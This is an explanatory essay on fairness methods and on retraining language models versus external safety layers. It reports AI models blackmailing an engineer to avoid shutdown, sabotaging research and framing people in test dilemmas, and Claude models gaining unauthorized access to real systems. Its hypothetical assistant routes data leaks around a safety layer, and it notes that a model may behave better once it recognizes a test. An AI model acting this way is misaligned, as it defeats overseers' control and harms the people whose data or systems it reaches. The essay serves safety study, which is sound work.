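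In one simulation, an employer had always hired on experience alone. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, and women tended to have longer hair. A constrained method made the hiring rates of men and women nearly equal by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, whom the employer would previously have hired, and accepted some less experienced men with long hair.

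The researchers found a milder version in records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. They added bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections, then trained models on the altered records. The other fields were weak predictors of gender, but the constrained method still relied on them. It changed 43 acceptances in the test data to rejections, five of them for women.

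| Method | Women's admission rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 71.4% |
| Constrained training | 77.6% |
| Group thresholds, same accuracy | 78.3% |
| Group thresholds, under 1% less accurate | about 100% |

Group thresholds also preserve the ranking within each group, so a woman is never rejected in favor of a woman with a lower score. Lipton and colleagues prove that thresholds are the most accurate way to reach a chosen ratio of selection rates. Like the theorem on equalized odds, the proof assumes that the scores are true probabilities.

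If the attribute is unavailable, engineers can estimate it. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit that also handles images and text, uses a second classifier to guess each person's group and sets a threshold for each guessed group. This allows post-processing without asking people for the attribute, but it can bring back the hair-length problem, because a woman whom the classifier mistakes for a man gets the men's threshold.

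### Images and text

Hardt and colleagues' theorem applies to images and text as well as tabular data, provided the scores are close to ideal and group membership is known. There is much less evidence about how often both conditions hold.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, developed a constrained training method and a post-processing method, neither of which needs the protected attribute at decision time. They tested both on photographs of faces but compared each only with other methods of the same type, so the results do not show which approach is better for images. On two tabular datasets, combining the two methods usually produced results between those of each method alone.

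A compromise is to train only a small part of the system. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) tested this on models that diagnose disease from chest X-rays. Lightweight adapter training reduced differences by sex, age and race about as well as, or better than, methods that retrain the full model, using a fraction of the computation. This is encouraging for corrections that need little computation, but it doesn't test thresholds, because the adapter learns new parameters.

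*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) applies post-processing to closed language models. Customers of these models cannot change the parameters, so constrained training is not available to them.

### What the law allows

Using group-specific thresholds, the method that did best in these tests, is legally risky in the United States. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment-related tests because of race or sex. A model that scores job applicants could well count as such a test, and group-specific thresholds would then be illegal even if they made hiring more accurate. Methods that use race or sex only in training avoid explicitly different cutoffs, so the law may push companies towards the kind of model that rewarded long hair. Lipton and colleagues warn that using such a model may still be unlawful discrimination.

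Other ways of correcting outputs are also legally uncertain. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, surveyed 75 state and federal bills from January 2022 to September 2024. The most common approach to AI bias was to regulate outputs, for example by requiring companies to test or adjust their systems' results. But in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because of racial disparities in the results. According to the chapter, this left doubt about whether correcting a disparity can itself be intentional discrimination, and the Court's later ruling against race-conscious university admissions increased that doubt. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 also directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that are neutral on their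 face but affect groups unequally.

European law provides for bias correction more explicitly. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as race when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. These conditions suit an audit or constrained training better than group-specific thresholds, which use the sensitive attribute in every new decision.

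## Retraining language models instead of filtering them

A lender can correct a trained predictor by moving a cutoff, because the predictor gives each applicant a single score. There is no single cutoff to move in a language model, which can do harm in far more ways than anyone can list. Retraining is attractive because it might reduce the model's tendency to cause a harmful outcome by every route at once, including routes that no rule mentions.

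Suppose engineers deduct 10 points for crossing any grass and retrain the delivery robot. The two lawns now score 6 and 5 instead of 16 and 15. The pavement still scores 11, so the robot should learn to use it. If the engineers deduct points only for crossing the lawn at number 12, the robot moves to number 14, as it did under the blocklist. Retraining on too narrow a set of cases can therefore produce the nearest unblocked strategy again.

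Developers can't write a penalty for everything a language model might do wrong, so they train it on examples and hope it *generalizes*, meaning that it also behaves well in situations the examples didn't cover. Whether it does seems to depend heavily on what the examples contain.

### Training on reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so an average of 22% of the time.

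The researchers first generated dilemmas similar to those in the test, kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well, and trained the model on them. The rate of bad behavior fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethical obligations, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant behaved as well in these responses as in the first set, but it also explained its actions. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

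The most efficient dataset consisted of conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faced a dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gave careful advice.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
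| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows look equally good, but the one trained on advice did best on a broader set of automated audits that neither dataset resembled. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models.

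The improvement did not come from the advice format alone. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

Training on documents also worked. When the researchers trained a model on texts about the constitution, mixed with stories about AI systems behaving well, blackmail in one scenario fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In another experiment, the benefit of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

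Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original problem mostly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. When placed in a dramatic situation with tools, the model seems to have drawn on what it had learned from fiction about how AI systems behave. It misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour apparently depended on the name.

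### When the lesson does not carry over

In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported that a similar idea mostly failed. The researchers made three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, an older reasoning model. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose the right action, another on documents about AI systems that chose the wrong one, and the third on neither set. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

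The copies ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. On five of seven chat tests, the copy trained on good examples scored about the same as the copy trained on bad ones, and each did better on one of the other two. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

The documents explained why each AI had avoided the alternative, so including reasons is evidently not enough. The result may differ from Anthropic's because Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with examples of good conversations, or with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect.

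Anthropic's researchers are also cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, published seven months earlier, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and highlighted the few that generalized well. Several of their variants barely worked. A company that retrains a model once, on the first examples it thinks of, should probably expect a result closer to the 15% than the 1%.

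Searching through many variants is becoming easier, though. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 run the search. It read the literature, proposed a method, trained a target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and tried again. For each of ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the best method also worked on a benchmark held back from the search, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. All ten failures already had public benchmarks, but a company whose assistant gets around a local rule would have to build its own test first.

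### Removing material before training

Another approach is to keep a model from learning what it would need to cause harm. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this by applying the tools of an ordinary safety layer, a keyword blocklist and a classifier, to the training data instead of the model's output. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms linked to biological threats, which was 8% to 9% of the documents.

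The filtered models scored no better than chance on these topics when tested with a question format that rules out most guessing tricks. Their general knowledge was unaffected. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier protections, added after the main training, typically failed within a few hundred.

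O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps take little computing. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. They think good attack data would be harder to get, since the dataset they used and its related tests cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so an agent with a search tool could look up what it had never learned. A second method, *circuit breaking*, helped by training the model so that harmful topics disrupt its internal activity. The model then answered poorly even when given the passage. But no combination of the two methods withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

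In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried removing data from the training of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose ability to exploit software flaws had been rising as training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security material in two later stages of training and removed it from both, while keeping general coding tasks. In Moonshot's test, the model was given a program's source code, a short hint, and three attempts to take control of the program.

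| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The K3 figure comes from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The new training would have added 57.2 points to the older model's score, and the cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth.

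This result is much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, probably for two reasons. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the cuts came after K3 had already learned whatever its own training data contained. Second, hacking depends largely on programming skill, and Moonshot kept the programming data. By contrast, a fact about a particular virus appears in relatively few documents, and a model can't easily work it out from the rest of biology.

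O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between knowledge and *propensities*, such as a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests. Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for propensities. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model needs some familiarity with such behaviour to avoid it. Topic filters can also miss a propensity, because subliminal learning can pass it on through lists of numbers.

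This leaves little to remove from the delivery robot or the office assistant. An assistant only needs the ability to send email to send a sales report to the wrong person, and that takes no special knowledge.

### Retraining that stays near the surface

O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier finding that fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them. One of their own experiments fits this finding well. When they trained models protected by circuit breaking on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, the protection quickly stopped working, while the models trained on filtered data still lacked knowledge of those threats. A company that adapts a protected model to its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident.

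A change to the parameters can therefore behave much like an external layer, with the added drawback that engineers can't see where it begins and ends.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked about the people who wrote them. The models linked African American English with worse character traits and less prestigious jobs, and in imaginary trials they were more likely to convict its speakers and sentence them to death. Training on human feedback had made models more positive about Black people when a prompt mentioned race openly, but the prejudice against the dialect remained. A developer who tested only prompts that openly mentioned race would have concluded that the training had worked.

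The newest model in that study was GPT-4, so its figures are out of date. In later résumé tests, Karvonen and Marks found gaps in the opposite direction, in favour of Black candidates. But they signalled race through names and colleges rather than dialect, so their results do not show whether the prejudice found in the earlier study has gone.

### What a layer does better

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. One version of their chatbot had an external classifier that caught unsafe messages and replaced the reply with a harmless one. Another had no classifier and learned to give safe replies from training examples that the researchers had altered. Both were safer than the original chatbot, but the version with the classifier was safer when people deliberately provoked it.

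Chatbots have changed a lot since then, and the nearest recent comparison is in *Deep Ignorance*, although both of the methods it compares change the model itself. Filtering the training data and circuit breaking failed against different attacks, and using them together generally gave the best protection. This suggests using a safety layer and retraining together where a company can afford both.

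A layer is also quick to add and remove. OpenAI could lift its mistaken block on the name "David Mayer" without changing the model, whereas undoing a training run means going back to an older model and losing the run's other improvements. An inspector can also read a blocklist in a way that nobody can read a retrained model's parameters. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests didn't cover.

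A safety layer's most valuable feature is probably its independence from the model. Suppose a retrained assistant still attempts something harmful in 2% of its tasks, and a layer misses 5% of harmful attempts. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, harm occurs in 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%, of tasks. If the attempts this assistant makes are exactly the ones the layer misses, harm occurs in 2% of tasks, the same as without the layer.

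Engineers can protect this independence by keeping the assistant's own explanations away from the layer, as Anthropic did with auto mode, but they can lose it if they use the layer's verdicts to train the model. A layer that reads a model's written reasoning depends on what the model writes, which is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

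All of these advantages disappear when a developer releases a model's parameters. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can run it without a filter, so Moonshot had to make its changes in training.

A layer's convenience can also keep it in place for too long. Google blocked the gorilla label in Photos as a quick patch, but the block was still there eight years later. Once the offensive labels stopped appearing, no new complaints pushed anyone to repair the underlying fault. A layer that works well removes the most visible evidence of such a fault, so engineers have to look for it.

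### Signs that a layer is no longer enough

The most direct evidence is how the policy behaves with the layer off. Engineers can test this on copies of real tasks, using invented data and an environment that is well isolated from outside systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which poor isolation let Claude models gain unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The models were deliberately running without their cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task.

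The number of blocks is easier to collect. If it stays high after engineers have made the instructions and refusals clearer, the policy probably still ranks the blocked actions highly. A fall is harder to interpret, because the policy may have stopped attempting the blocked actions or may have found a way around the layer. Engineers can tell which happened only by having people check finished tasks, including those in which the layer blocked nothing. A growing list of rules is also a warning sign, especially if most new rules cover variants of old ones.

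Suppose an office assistant sometimes sends customer data outside the company, and a safety layer blocks the routes engineers have listed. Each month the company retrains the assistant on tasks it completed, including a few where it got around a block unnoticed. In January and July, engineers run the assistant on the same 1,000 copied tasks, once with the layer off and once with it on, and people check every result.

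| Per 1,000 tasks | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaked, layer off | 80 | 82 |
| Tasks with a block, layer on | 76 | 58 |
| Data leaked by a listed route, layer on | 4 | 3 |
| Data leaked by an unlisted route, layer on | 2 | 29 |
| Rules in the layer | 6 | 31 |

Total leaks with the layer on rose from 6 in January to 32 in July. The layer prevented 74 of 80 leaks (92.5%) in January but only 50 of 82 (61%) in July, despite having five times as many rules. Counting blocks or testing the layer alone would not have shown this decline. Blocks fell by 24%, which might suggest that the assistant was improving, and the layer missed about 5% of attempts by listed routes in both months (4 of 80 in January and 3 of 61 in July).

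With the layer off, the assistant leaks data about as often as before, which helps to explain the change. The difference of 2 in 1,000 could easily be chance. In July, 21 of the 82 leaks went straight to a route that no rule covered, and another 8 switched to one after a block. More rules might close those routes for a while, but the 25 rules added since January had not stopped the leaks from increasing.

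The company now tries two kinds of retraining and repeats the audit. One teaches the assistant to refuse the listed routes. The other teaches it why customer data should stay inside the company, and engineers leave several known routes out of the training examples to test whether the lesson carries over to those routes.

| Leaks per 1,000 tasks | Layer off | Layer on |
|---|---|---|
| July assistant | 82 | 32 |
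| Retrained on listed routes | 35 | 35 |
| Retrained on reasons | 20 | 5 |

Both kinds of retraining seem to help a great deal when the layer is off, but only retraining on reasons helps when it is on. The assistant retrained on listed routes makes all of its 35 leaks by other routes, so the layer catches none of them. The company is no better off than before, because retraining and the layer stop the same leaks. The assistant retrained on reasons makes 16 of its 20 leaks by listed routes, and the layer misses about one of those. With the 4 leaks by other routes, about 5 get through. The company should choose this assistant and keep the layer.

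If July's results had matched January's, there would have been little reason to retrain. Six leaks per 1,000 tasks might be tolerable for sales figures, but not for medical records. In that case, the better fix might be to withdraw the assistant's permission to send anything outside the company, if it can do its work without that permission.

An audit like this can mislead if the assistant recognizes the copied tasks as a test and behaves better than usual. OpenAI lists this as an open problem for its experiments, because training on documents about AI safety might make a model better at recognizing tests without making it safer. The company running the audit can check by having people read a random sample of the assistant's real work each month. If leaks are clearly more common there than in the copied tasks with the layer on, the audit's figures are too low.
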